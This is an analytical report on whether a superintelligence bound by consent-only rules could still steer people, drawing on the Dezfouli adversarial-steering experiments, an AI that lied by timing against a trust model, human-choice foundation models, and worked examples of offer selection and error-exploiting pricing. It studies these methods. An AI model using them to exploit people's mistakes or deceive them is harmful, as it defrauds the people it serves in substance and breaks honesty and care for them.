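# Whether a superintelligence that knows human psychology could manipulate people within a voluntary-choice system

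## What a voluntary-choice system is and why people hope it would be safe

A voluntary-choice system is a set of rules under which artificial intelligences (AIs) may affect people only through offers and exchanges that those people accept and are free to refuse. Several writers on the future of AI have proposed such systems as a way for humans to live alongside superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting people. The better-known proposal is value alignment, in which engineers try to build AIs that want what is good for humans. A voluntary-choice system allows an AI to want anything, as long as it gets what it wants by making deals.

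An AI that can predict how people decide might get them to accept the deals it wants without breaking any rules. Defenders of a voluntary-choice system can reply that the same knowledge would let an AI find people better options than they would find alone.

### The rules

An AI in such a system may not use or threaten force, take what belongs to someone else, or lie about what it is offering. Nothing changes hands until the person accepts. Anyone who says no keeps what they had, and anyone in a continuing arrangement can leave it. The fullest statement of the idea is a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on advanced technologies. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), a chapter of the revised version, describes the core of the idea as the freedom to say no to an interaction without being forced into it.

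These rules depend on first settling who owns what, which is hard in some cases. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a Bayesian Investor blog post replying to the book, asks whether the waste heat from a large population of AIs is an involuntary interaction with everyone living on the same planet. It also cites the Amish communities that object to putting orange safety triangles on their buggies. Whether the government violates their freedom to refuse by requiring the triangles seems to depend on whether a road is property or a commons, and the principle of voluntary interaction doesn't settle that.

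The rules govern what an AI does to people's bodies and belongings, and whether its statements are true, but they leave a larger gap that has nothing to do with property. They don't limit how much the AI may know about the person it is dealing with, how many offers it may draft before showing her one, or why it shows her that one on a Sunday night.

### The argument of "Gaming the Future"

People disagree about what a good future would contain, and artificial minds may want things that humans find very alien. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) therefore proposes relying on consent, which doesn't require agreement on goals. Each person decides for her own reasons whether to join a voluntary exchange, and "We tend to only consent to moves from which we expect benefit", so an exchange that both sides accept should leave both better off. Economists call a change that leaves somebody better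 off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, even if an AI keeps 99% of the gain. Over very many exchanges, civilisation should drift towards states that are, in the words of the Foresight Institute's *Overview* from the original edition, "better for everyone by their own standards". The book cites falling violence and improvements in health and education as historical evidence for this.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, has argued that almost any advanced AI will want to keep existing and to acquire resources, whatever its other goals. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the original version of the book's AI chapter, holds that these drives do no harm if an AI can satisfy them only through voluntary cooperation. It says of AIs that, in a voluntary world with many centres of power, "we need not worry about their goal structure".

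The Foresight authors expect AIs to keep the rule because it is a Schelling point, not out of goodness. A Schelling point is a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to, in the way that two armies may stop at a river. Cheating weakens a norm that also protects the cheater. This works while each player is small compared with the rest, and the authors concede that one entity large enough to rival everybody else combined could break it. They are therefore interested in arrangements that set powers against each other, such as the US Constitution and the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Duettmann credits the Peace with a mechanism that pulled Europe back whenever it drifted towards centralisation.

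The weak step comes earlier, in the words "tend" and "expect". An offer's perceived value, p, is how much better accepting looks to a person than refusing when she chooses. Its real value, v, is how much better accepting is by her own considered standards. Her error is e = p − v. She accepts when p is above zero but benefits only when v is, so her acceptance shows that she benefits only if e is smaller than p. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth £20,000 more than its price but has missed damp that lowers its value by £30,000. She has consented to losing £10,000, and the seller may not have known about the damp either.

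The Foresight book's rule of thumb is a reasonable bet among humans, since buyers and sellers are about equally able to fool and see through each other. The book recognises that this could change. It observes that people are bad at faking their motives, that much of civilisation's stability depends on this, and that a trading partner with an unlimited ability to fake would be frightening. It proposes better tools for cooperation, including AI assistants that negotiate on people's behalf. But the danger it describes is deceit, which the rule against fraud covers, at least on paper. That rule doesn't cover the sale of the damp house, because nobody deceived the buyer.

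### Shared law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, came to a similar view by thinking about emigration. A person forced to move abroad would look for a country where her skills fetched a good price, the things she liked were cheap, and nobody was likely to rob or kill her. Similarly, Hanson argued, if robots mostly get what they want through mutually agreeable exchange, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". He thought two groups had missed this point. When he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. Experts at a workshop soon afterwards mostly agreed that robots needed the right values. But an emigrant would not look for a country of short and sickly people, or choose one by reading surveys of its inhabitants' values.

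For a future in which robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson compares humans to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who respect their savings. Hanson thinks robots would respect humans' savings if the law that protected humans was also the law that kept the peace among robots. In a rich enough universe, humanity's "retirement income" would then buy a comfortable place, though not a central one.

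Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* defends this view against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that an AI merely neutral about some human values would in the long run produce a world that did not conform to them. Hanson sees only the ordinary reasons people fear foreigners: an evolved fear of strangers, worry that the rich will outbid them, and worry about war and theft. He thinks differing values matter mainly to the fear of strangers, which trade, contracts, law and treaties have long since made a poor guide. He takes outbidding more seriously, noting that most horses could not earn their keep once cars arrived. His remedy is modest savings now and secure property later, with humans and AIs living intermingled under the same institutions.

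That list leaves out the neighbour who keeps every law but makes offers that people later regret accepting. Retirees with savings tend to meet such neighbours. Property law stops others from taking a retiree's savings, but it does much less to stop the retiree from signing them away.

A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* asked why engineers who can build robots that value obeying the law shouldn't give them other good values too. One answer is that engineers might not have to build in obedience to the law, because a superintelligence would find obeying it profitable.

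### Whether trade pays better than seizure

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which discusses Hanson's claim, begins with the observation that, at first glance, a creature with the power to take someone's property will do so when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what the owner would have produced with it. The economic case for trade is that, by this test, stealing will often not be worthwhile.

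Part of the case for such a system is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 1,000 engines or refine 100 tonnes of zinc, while a human crew can design one engine or refine ten tonnes. The AI is better at both. But it gives up ten engines for each tonne of zinc it refines, while the crew gives up only a tenth of an engine, so both gain if the crew refines zinc and trades it for engines at any rate between these. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that such trades can occur even between civilisations of very different technological capability, and that specialisation and invention keep increasing what there is to share. This is correct, but it only compares trading with having no dealings at all. A powerful AI could also take the crew's refinery and run it better.

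Law is supposed to close off that option. In an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the fight would badly harm both. They propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and both would have something to lose by fighting.

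The most careful treatment of the choice between trading and taking is by the economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than putting up with it, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. Thompson then takes the humans' advantages away one at a time. When they cannot punish the AI but can flee to a rival, it skims, taking little enough that they stay. When they cannot flee either, it taxes them, leaving them enough to go on producing. In both cases the AI holds back from taking everything if

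δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is its gain from taking everything once, T is its gain per period from taking moderately, s is what it gets per period after people have fled or lost heart, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI shows restraint when δ is at least two-thirds. The last case is an AI with only one chance to grab. Here people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and since nobody can steal zinc that does not yet exist, a patient enough AI pays for it in advance.

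Thompson calls this an optimistic take, and it is a hopeful argument against extinction, but its support for a voluntary-choice system is more mixed. The AI trades when humans can punish it or can hold back their output. In the middle cases it never trades, because skimming and taxing gain it more. Self-interest therefore gives an AI a reason to live within rules that something else enforces, but does not itself enforce them. Thompson also assumes the point now in dispute, that humans know a good price for zinc and get their highest payoff whenever the AI trades with them.

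### Orangutans and systematic mistakes

One reader of the book's AI chapter objected by comparing humans to orangutans. The reader argued that voluntary interaction has been very good for humans but of little use to orangutans, who are poor at taking part in human society and contribute nothing to the economy, even though they specialise in things humans do not. The strongest chess player is a machine working without a human, and adding an orangutan would not help it either. On this view, people would be pushed to the margins as orangutans are now, and would lose whatever a fairly loose set of rules allowed others to take.

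This is a little unfair as a forecast about a voluntary-choice system. The Foresight paper attributes human atrocities against animals to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. No orangutan has ever held title to its forest or been able to turn down a logging company, whereas humans in the proposed system could do both. But if a court gave an orangutan title to its forest and the power to sell it, somebody would try to buy the forest for a crate of fruit.

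The reader's other, more damaging objection is that people make systematic mistakes, judged by common sense, so the trades they accept need not be Pareto improvements in the ordinary sense either. Random errors partly cancel out over many trades, but errors in the same direction add up, and anyone who knows the direction can profit from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Devil's Offers" is about options of this sort, which harm the people who are offered them. The standard economic theorems in favour of markets give no protection here because, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, they measure welfare by preference, as shown for instance in what people are disposed to buy, and by that measure the fruit was a good deal.

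An obvious repair is to allow only trades that really benefit people, but the objector replies that someone would then have to work out which trades those are. They would have to turn common sense about what is good for humans into a system, and correct it where it contradicts itself or is wrong. Doing this would solve key parts of the value alignment problem, which the voluntary approach was meant to avoid.

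This argument seems right against a complete filter but too strong against partial ones. A cooling-off period, for example, catches some regretted purchases without any theory of the good life. Knowing which trades help people is also different from caring whether they do. A superintelligence that predicts people well would probably gain much of this knowledge by trading with them, and it would be as useful for swindling them as for helping them.

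### What is left when force is ruled out

The rest of this report assumes that the system holds against force and hacking, so no AI can break into a bank or a power station, property is secure, and a person who refuses an offer is left where she was. This is a generous assumption. The AI chapter of the Foresight book likewise starts from the assumption that computer security is already solved. That leaves only influence to examine.

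Suppose an AI wants the zinc under a farm, and the farmer is free to keep it. The AI has a choice model, which is learned from data and predicts what a person will choose given what she has seen and done. The AI can use this model to compare menus. A menu is the set of options put before her, together with their order, their timing and what happens if she does nothing. The AI can also personalise, fitting the offer and the message to what it knows about this farmer. Steering means arranging any of this to move her choice towards a chosen target, whether or not the target is good for her. Manipulation is steering that wrongs her, and accounts differ on what makes it wrong. Counsel is influence she has no ground to complain of, such as sound advice. She might also have an adviser AI, which works for her and checks the offers others make.

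Whether she should worry depends partly on whether the AI could steer her. That depends on how well a choice model predicts a single person and how much control prediction gives.

Another question is whether the AI would want to manipulate people. The rules give it a motive. If it can get resources from humans only with their consent, its drive to acquire resources, which the Foresight paper describes as harmless under these conditions, becomes a drive to obtain consent. An AI that needs nothing from the farmer may leave her alone, but one that is fond of her may also steer her for her own good.

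The rules might not forbid this kind of manipulation. An AI that never lied, threatened or set out to create an addiction could still persuade someone to accept a plan that would have horrified her at the start, by using familiar comparisons and leading her through many steps, each too small for her to object to. The rules define fraud as making false statements, so the AI would not commit fraud if it persuaded the farmer to sell by telling her only true things, chosen from thousands for their effect on her.

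## How a model of human choice can be turned into steering

A choice model only predicts what a person will choose. To steer her, an AI also needs a way to search its possible actions for ones that the model predicts will lead her to the choice the AI wants. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built both parts and tested them on several hundred people. The stakes were about a cent per choice, but the method is general.

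### Fitting the model, then training against it

The researchers began with records of people doing a simple task while nobody was trying to influence them. To these records they fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, so that its predictions depend on everything that has happened so far. After each choice the network takes in what the person did, what reward she got and what is on her screen, and it outputs a probability for each thing she might do next. Training adjusts the network to make

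L = −Σ log p(the choice the person actually made)

as small as possible, summed over all people and all choices. A network that gives a low probability to something a person then does pays heavily for it. These networks were tiny. According to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the largest one they fitted to people had ten units and the smallest had three.

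They then froze the network and used it as a stand-in for a person. A second system, which they call the adversary, controlled the stand-in's inputs and scored points when the stand-in behaved as the researchers wanted. The adversary improved by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by the score. Training took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far too many to run on real people.

Finally, new people did the task. The fitted network now only tracked each person's choices in its internal state, and in most of the experiments the adversary used that state to choose what the person would see or earn next. Neither system was retrained for individual people, so all the personalisation came from this running summary of what the person had done in the last few minutes.

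### A hundred clicks and fifty rewards

In the first task, a person chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face meant she had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and her click couldn't change that decision. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't simply give one square more rewards. Even so, 157 people recruited online chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

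The adversary achieved all of this by timing the rewards, since a reward affects a person only if she chooses its square when it is available. In simulations against the fitted network, the adversary typically rewarded the target square several times in a row, until the simulated person had settled there. It then used up the other square's rewards while she was unlikely to click it. Meanwhile it rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed her behaviour. If she switched squares, a short burst of rewards on the target brought her back. One simulated person had a habit of trying the other square once and leaving if she got no reward, so the adversary placed a reward there immediately after she left each time.

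Every reward was real, and players could always click the other square. If the rules of a voluntary-choice system had applied to this game, it is hard to say which one the adversary would have broken.

The method works much better when the adversary is trained for the kind of chooser it faces. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learner, a standard artificial learner that keeps a running estimate of each option's worth and updates it after each reward. This adversary got the Q-learner to pick the target 73.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries in simulation, the one trained for people got a model of the Q-learner to pick the target only 55.2% of the time. The one trained for the Q-learner reached 58.1% against the model of people, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained for people. Each mismatched adversary kept less than a third of the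 matched adversary's gain over 50%. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They found that models of human reward learning succeed only if they include flexible memories that track the past in detail, which a running estimate of each option's worth does not provide.

The figure was also lower for people than for the model, at 70% compared with 76.4%. The researchers tentatively attribute the gap to differences between the people who supplied the data and those who took the test.

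### Errors and misplaced trust

In the second task, people saw a shape on each of 350 trials. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of trials, and hold back for the rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual, including how they were responding. Even with so little to work with, it produced a modest 23% increase in errors. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people in the earlier data had made more errors, but it still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have put people on their guard.

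The third task more closely resembles business. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee then returned none, some or all of the tripled amount. The researchers collected data from 232 people playing against a trustee that repaid at random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a profit-seeking trustee has to balance keeping money now against repaying enough to attract later investments.

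The profit-seeking adversary played the trustee against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone opened with a very small investment, it sent back as much as 75% to encourage a larger one. It earned significantly more than the random trustee did, while a version trained to equalise earnings narrowed the gap between the players. The adversary never promised to repay anything, but people inferred from its early repayments how it would act later, and it had chosen those repayments to produce that inference.

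### Whether a better model steers better

Choice architecture, the practice of arranging options so that people choose differently, has mostly relied on psychological rules of thumb. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, proposed using a quantitative model of the chooser to search for the best arrangement. The game with two squares comes from their proposal. If the designer has to fix the rewards in advance, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place them, far too many to compare by intuition. In simulations with a Q-learner as the chooser, a schedule optimised for that model led it to choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed by intuition achieved 55%, slightly better than the 53% from a schedule optimised for a rival model called CATIE.

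They then invited researchers to compete at steering more than 3,000 real people. Among the schedules fixed in advance, the one built with CATIE won, although CATIE had served as the wrong model in the simulation. Technion UK's news release *Beyond intuition* (2025) presents the results as evidence that mathematical models can influence people more effectively than psychological intuition can.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning entry in the part of the competition where the algorithm could react to each click in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. By contrast, this entry used no fitted model of choice. Its designers guessed that people like regularity for its own sake. The target square gave a reward on every second click at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth, so that a person who stayed could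 spot and confirm each new pattern. If she tried the other square, the pattern paused until she came back. The two versions of the algorithm averaged 69.8%, about five points better than the best fixed schedule and almost the same as Dezfouli's adversary in the same game.

One good idea about people therefore did as well as a learned model with a trained adversary. This weakens the claim that steering needs machine learning, but it isn't reassuring, because a superintelligence would presumably have good ideas about people too. But the learned approach let Dezfouli and colleagues use the same procedure for squares, shapes and investments without needing a new psychological principle each time.

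Steering also reduced the rewards people collected in the competition. Those facing the pattern algorithm collected about 25 of the 50 rewards, which is what they would have expected from tossing a coin before each click. Those who divided their clicks fairly evenly collected 28 on average, against 24.6 for the rest. Tossing a coin would also have made people impossible to steer, since the placement of rewards can't influence a coin. But choosing at random is a sensible defence only when the options are about equally good.

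A third comparison is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with an AI that gave bad advice. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with the AI as their assistant. After discussing each question, team members divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points it had placed on correct answers. For ten rounds the AI was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15 it tried to lower the team's score. Lying every time would have lost the team's trust, so it used a model of how trust changes to decide when to lie. It lied by backing the answer of the team's most accurate member so far, in a round when that member was wrong.

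The AI attacking 12 of the teams used a trust model that was a formula from psychology, based on counts of right and wrong answers. The AI attacking the other 13 used a small neural network fitted to data from the game. The attack with the neural network clearly lowered scores (p < 0.01) and did more damage than the attack with the formula (p < 0.05), whose own effect could have been chance (p = 0.12). The two attackers also had different scoring rules and planned different distances ahead, so the trust model may not explain all of the difference. The teams learned to distrust the AI only after it had done significant harm. A rule against fraud would forbid these lies, but it would still let the same AI use the same trust model to decide when to give its best advice and when to keep quiet.

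### How well models predict people

Each model in these experiments covered a single task, which was normal until recently. Even within a single task, prediction was hard. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition to predict how people choose between lotteries. Someone would have had to watch about 24 people face a new choice before their average predicted the next person better than the best model did. That model combined machine learning with psychological theory. The only entry that used no theory came sixteenth out of 20.

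*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model with a far wider scope. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In every experiment but one, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised models did. Its average score on the logarithmic measure given earlier was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64 and e^(−0.56) about 0.57, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, and the specialised models gave 57%. Centaur also predicted choices better than the original Llama when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, added an option, or moved to logic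 puzzles unlike anything in Centaur's training.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. This may be a serious objection in psychology, but it matters less here, since a steerer only needs to know what the farmer will do, not why.

A more relevant objection is that Centaur exploits shortcuts. People tend to repeat themselves, so a model can score well by continuing the pattern of a person's past choices and ignoring what the choices are about. In earlier tests on a handful of experiments, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when it saw little besides past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models trained on the same data. These models do use the content, since they lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse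 than chance when the content of the stimuli and the feedback was blanked out but the past choices were left in place.

A steerer needs to know how a person would respond if the content changed, and a model can use the content without knowing this. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this with simulated choosers whose true rule was known. In one condition, the choosers' preferences depended entirely on past rewards. A version of Llama trained on their choices predicted them almost as well as the true rule did, scoring 0.392 against 0.356, where lower is better. Xie then replaced each chooser's record of rewards with another chooser's. The true rule's predictions changed so much that its score worsened by 2.07, but Llama's worsened by only 0.19. Llama had relied largely on the choices, which already partly reflected the rewards. An AI that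 trusted it would have wrongly concluded that rewards hardly mattered to these choosers. The test was harsh because the swapped histories were unlike anything in the training data, but an adversary also tends to create unusual histories.

Dezfouli's trust game avoided much of this problem because the trustee in the training data repaid at random. No hidden factor determined which repayment a person received, so the records showed how different repayments affected people. A system trying to steer people has a large advantage if it can run experiments rather than only observe.

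### Newer models and individual people

Models since Centaur have drawn on more kinds of data. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur with Socrates, trained on social-science surveys, and OSim-8B, trained on conversation and role-play. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. It found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that in one family of models the gap grew with each generation. The latest chatbot is therefore not the best model to use. Further training on human choices can reverse the decline, as Centaur's better predictions on the new experiments showed.

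In the same study, the researchers told the models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant's choices.

Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues released in November 2026 with *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, does better with individuals. It predicts what a person will say or choose next from her own answers, essays or posts. Its average accuracy across 29 areas was 0.504, while leading general models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, so 0.504 is better than random guessing. But 23 of the 29 areas are questionnaires and attitude surveys, and predicting a person's next answer from her previous ones is much easier than predicting whether she will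 sell her land.

Chiron's results on groups may matter more for steering. It predicted the direction of an effect, such as which wording would raise a rating, about nine times out of ten in experiments it had not seen. Its estimates of effect size were off by 0.224 on average, on a scale where psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. An AI with this model could often tell which of two messages would work better on a crowd, but not reliably how much better.

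### From cents to farms

The steering experiments all involved low-stakes decisions. In Dezfouli's experiments, people earned 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward or unit of money. A person who clicks squares for a cent has little reason to wonder who is placing the rewards. Someone deciding whether to sell a farm might wait a day, ask her sister or hire a surveyor, and the model would also have to predict what the sister and the surveyor would say.

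The tasks were also short and gave immediate feedback. Musaffar and colleagues warn that their method requires quick feedback on who was right, but real outcomes are often late or ambiguous, and that people may behave differently over longer periods. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur, one of the broad models, has no visual, spatial or motor abilities, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that its data come mostly from people in rich Western countries.

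The most basic difficulty is that steering tends to push people into conditions unlike those in the model's training data. An adversary searches for inputs that make the model predict the target choice, and may find ones that exploit a weakness in the model that people don't share. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason. Oh and Gobet found that eight models of very different sizes scored within 0.028 of one another on new participants in familiar experiments, but the spread grew to 0.244 on unfamiliar experiments, where the larger models did better.

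### What a superintelligence could add

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest, but didn't try, a remedy for failures outside the training data. If the first attempt at steering fails, the experimenter adds the new behaviour to the data, refits the model and tries again. They conjecture that repeating this will often eventually produce the desired behaviour. In a voluntary-choice system, ordinary trade would supply the data, because each acceptance or refusal would show an AI how someone responded to its offer. An AI that made millions of offers could vary some of them at random, and no rule described so far would stop it. It could then learn how price, timing and wording affect people's choices, which observation alone can't reliably show.

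A superintelligence would also have more options than the adversary in the game with two squares, which had four possible moves on each trial: pay on both squares, on neither, or on one or the other. An AI making offers can change the goods, the terms and the timing, and it can talk to the person. More options help only if the AI can tell which of them will work, but a superintelligence would be able to reason about people in addition to fitting statistical models to their behavior. The pattern algorithm reached 70% with a single idea, and its designers described several of their choices as arbitrary.

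Random variation in behaviour must set some limit on prediction. Oh and Gobet's models scored close together on familiar experiments, as though they had reached such a limit, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. They suggest using such models to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment anyone could predict. But that estimate depends on the information the model has. A click that looks random given the last 50 clicks might look less random to an AI that knew the person had slept badly or was late for a train. Oh and Gobet also can't rule out structure in the data that their training method misses. Nobody knows how much of the behaviour would still look random to a far better observer with far more data.

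The unpredictability that remains may protect people less than it seems to, because an AI can steer a choice by raising its probability, without predicting it with certainty. Suppose the farmer has a 5% chance of accepting an offer on any given evening, for reasons no model can capture. If the AI asks on 20 evenings and her moods are independent, the chance that she accepts at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the AI can pick evenings on which her chance is 10%, the figure rises to 88%. Real people get annoyed by repeated offers and become more resistant, so these numbers are too high. But repetition still favors the AI, because it can ask again after each refusal, and she loses the farm if she accepts once. Unpredictability protects her better when the AI gets only one attempt, or when it needs her in particular rather than any one of a thousand farmers.

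Chaos is a different limit. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so better measurement adds little foresight. If errors about somebody's life doubled every month, an AI that measured it a thousand times more precisely could predict only about ten months further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Human lives may well be like this, since so much depends on chance meetings and illnesses. If so, even a superintelligence could not plan today the exact sequence of events that would lead a farmer to sell in 20 years.

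Steering doesn't usually require such a plan, because the AI can adjust after each choice. The adversary in the game with two squares did this, so it didn't need to know at the first click what a person would do at the ninetieth. Chaos is a much greater obstacle to an AI that makes the farmer one offer a year than to one that keeps her accounts and talks to her every morning.

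## Choosing which offers people see

An AI trying to get the zinc under a farm can draft thousands of offers, use its choice model to predict the farmer's answer to each, and show her only the few that serve that goal. It doesn't have to change her mind about anything, and she can still refuse every offer she sees.

### Real value, error and profit

Let v(x) be the real value of offer x to the farmer and e(x) her error about it. As before, she accepts when the two add up to more than zero, and if several offers pass that test she takes the one with the highest total. The AI gains g(x) if she accepts. Its problem is to

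maximise g(x), subject to v(x) + e(x) > 0.

The farmer's welfare affects the solution only through the constraint that she accept the offer, and her mistakes also affect whether she accepts. An AI that solves this problem has no reason to care whether she accepts an offer because it is good or because she has misjudged it, even if the AI wishes her no harm.

Suppose there are three possible offers:

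| Offer | Real value | Error | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | −20 | 25 | 5 |

Offer A would be best for her, but she refuses it. If the AI shows her A and B, she takes B and gains 4 points. If it shows her all three offers, she takes C, which looks one point better than B, and loses 20. Adding C leaves her 24 points worse off, though nobody forced her. An extra option is harmless only to someone who can tell which options to ignore, although economists often treat it as harmless because a person can decline it.

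The AI can do better still if it also sets prices. Say that something is really worth w to the farmer, costs the AI c to supply, and sells at price t. She buys if w + e − t is above zero, so an AI that knows w and e exactly will set t a penny below w + e. Its profit is then almost

(w − c) + e,

and the farmer, who has paid nearly w + e for something worth w, is worse off by almost exactly e. The part in brackets is the gain that the trade creates. The rest is her error, which the AI has turned into profit. In the example, the AI can raise the price of C by only 1 point while B is on the menu, because any more would send her back to B. If it leaves B out, it can raise the price by nearly 5, and she loses nearly 25, which is her whole error.

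The same formula shows which mistakes the AI would want to correct. When she underrates something, e is negative and the AI has to charge less, so it gains by explaining the thing honestly. But an honest explanation costs it money if she overrates the thing, as it does for firms with hidden charges. An AI could therefore explain offers like A patiently and truthfully while volunteering nothing about offers like C.

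Exact knowledge of e is a strong assumption, but an AI can still profit without it. Suppose an AI sells something worthless that costs nothing to supply, and the most that people would pay for it is spread evenly between £0 and £100. If the AI knows only this, it does best by charging everyone £50. Half of them buy, so it makes an average of £25 per person, including those who don't buy. If it has a better choice model and can predict each person's limit, it can sell to almost everyone and make an average of £50 per person, which doubles both its profit and the number of victims.

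### Levers that change how an option looks

The AI can change the errors people make by rearranging the offers they see. Behavioural scientists call such a change a nudge if it leaves every option open and hardly alters what each one costs.

The best-known way to influence a choice is to set the default, the option people get if they do nothing. When Disney World replaced soda and fries with juice, fruit and vegetables as the default in children's meals, calories consumed fell 21% and fat 44%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*.

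Order and grouping can also affect what people choose. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022) describes an experiment in which 750 people imagined choosing dinner in a restaurant. Fewer picked a vegetarian dish when the menu put those dishes in a separate section. That section also came last, which might have explained the result, but a later experiment that balanced the order found an effect in the same direction.

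A decoy is an option that nobody is supposed to take. An AI that wants the farmer to sell for £500,000 could also offer her £480,000 on the same terms, to make the larger sum look generous. Framing means describing the same facts more attractively, so that she hears about keeping the house and a quarter of the land rather than losing the other three-quarters.

The timing of an offer matters partly because of people's moods and partly because of their money. People spend and gamble more freely with money they have just won. *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, a meta-analysis of this "house-money effect", found an increase of about 1.3 times for yes-or-no choices. An AI selling something to the farmer could wait until after a good harvest to make its offer.

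### How large the effects are

Researchers usually measure these effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies covering about two million people. The average effect was d = 0.43, after a small correction to the published figure. If results follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would score higher than about two-thirds of the people who were not nudged.

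Journals prefer positive results, however, so studies in which a nudge failed may never appear in print. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many such results are missing. Almost nothing remained:

| Kind of lever | Average d before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
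| Structure (arranging the options, as defaults do) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Information (describing the options) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance (helping people act on their intentions, as reminders do) | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The evidence counted against any average effect for information and assistance nudges. It was inconclusive for structure nudges, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08.

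DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, dealt with missing studies more cleanly by collecting every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which test such levers for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which the small size of the academic trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges.

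Even 1.4 points may be a little high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive evidence that the units reported results selectively, mainly by leaving out nudges that backfired. But other evidence also points to a small but nonzero average effect. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training, and found an average effect of 0.063 after correcting for publication bias.

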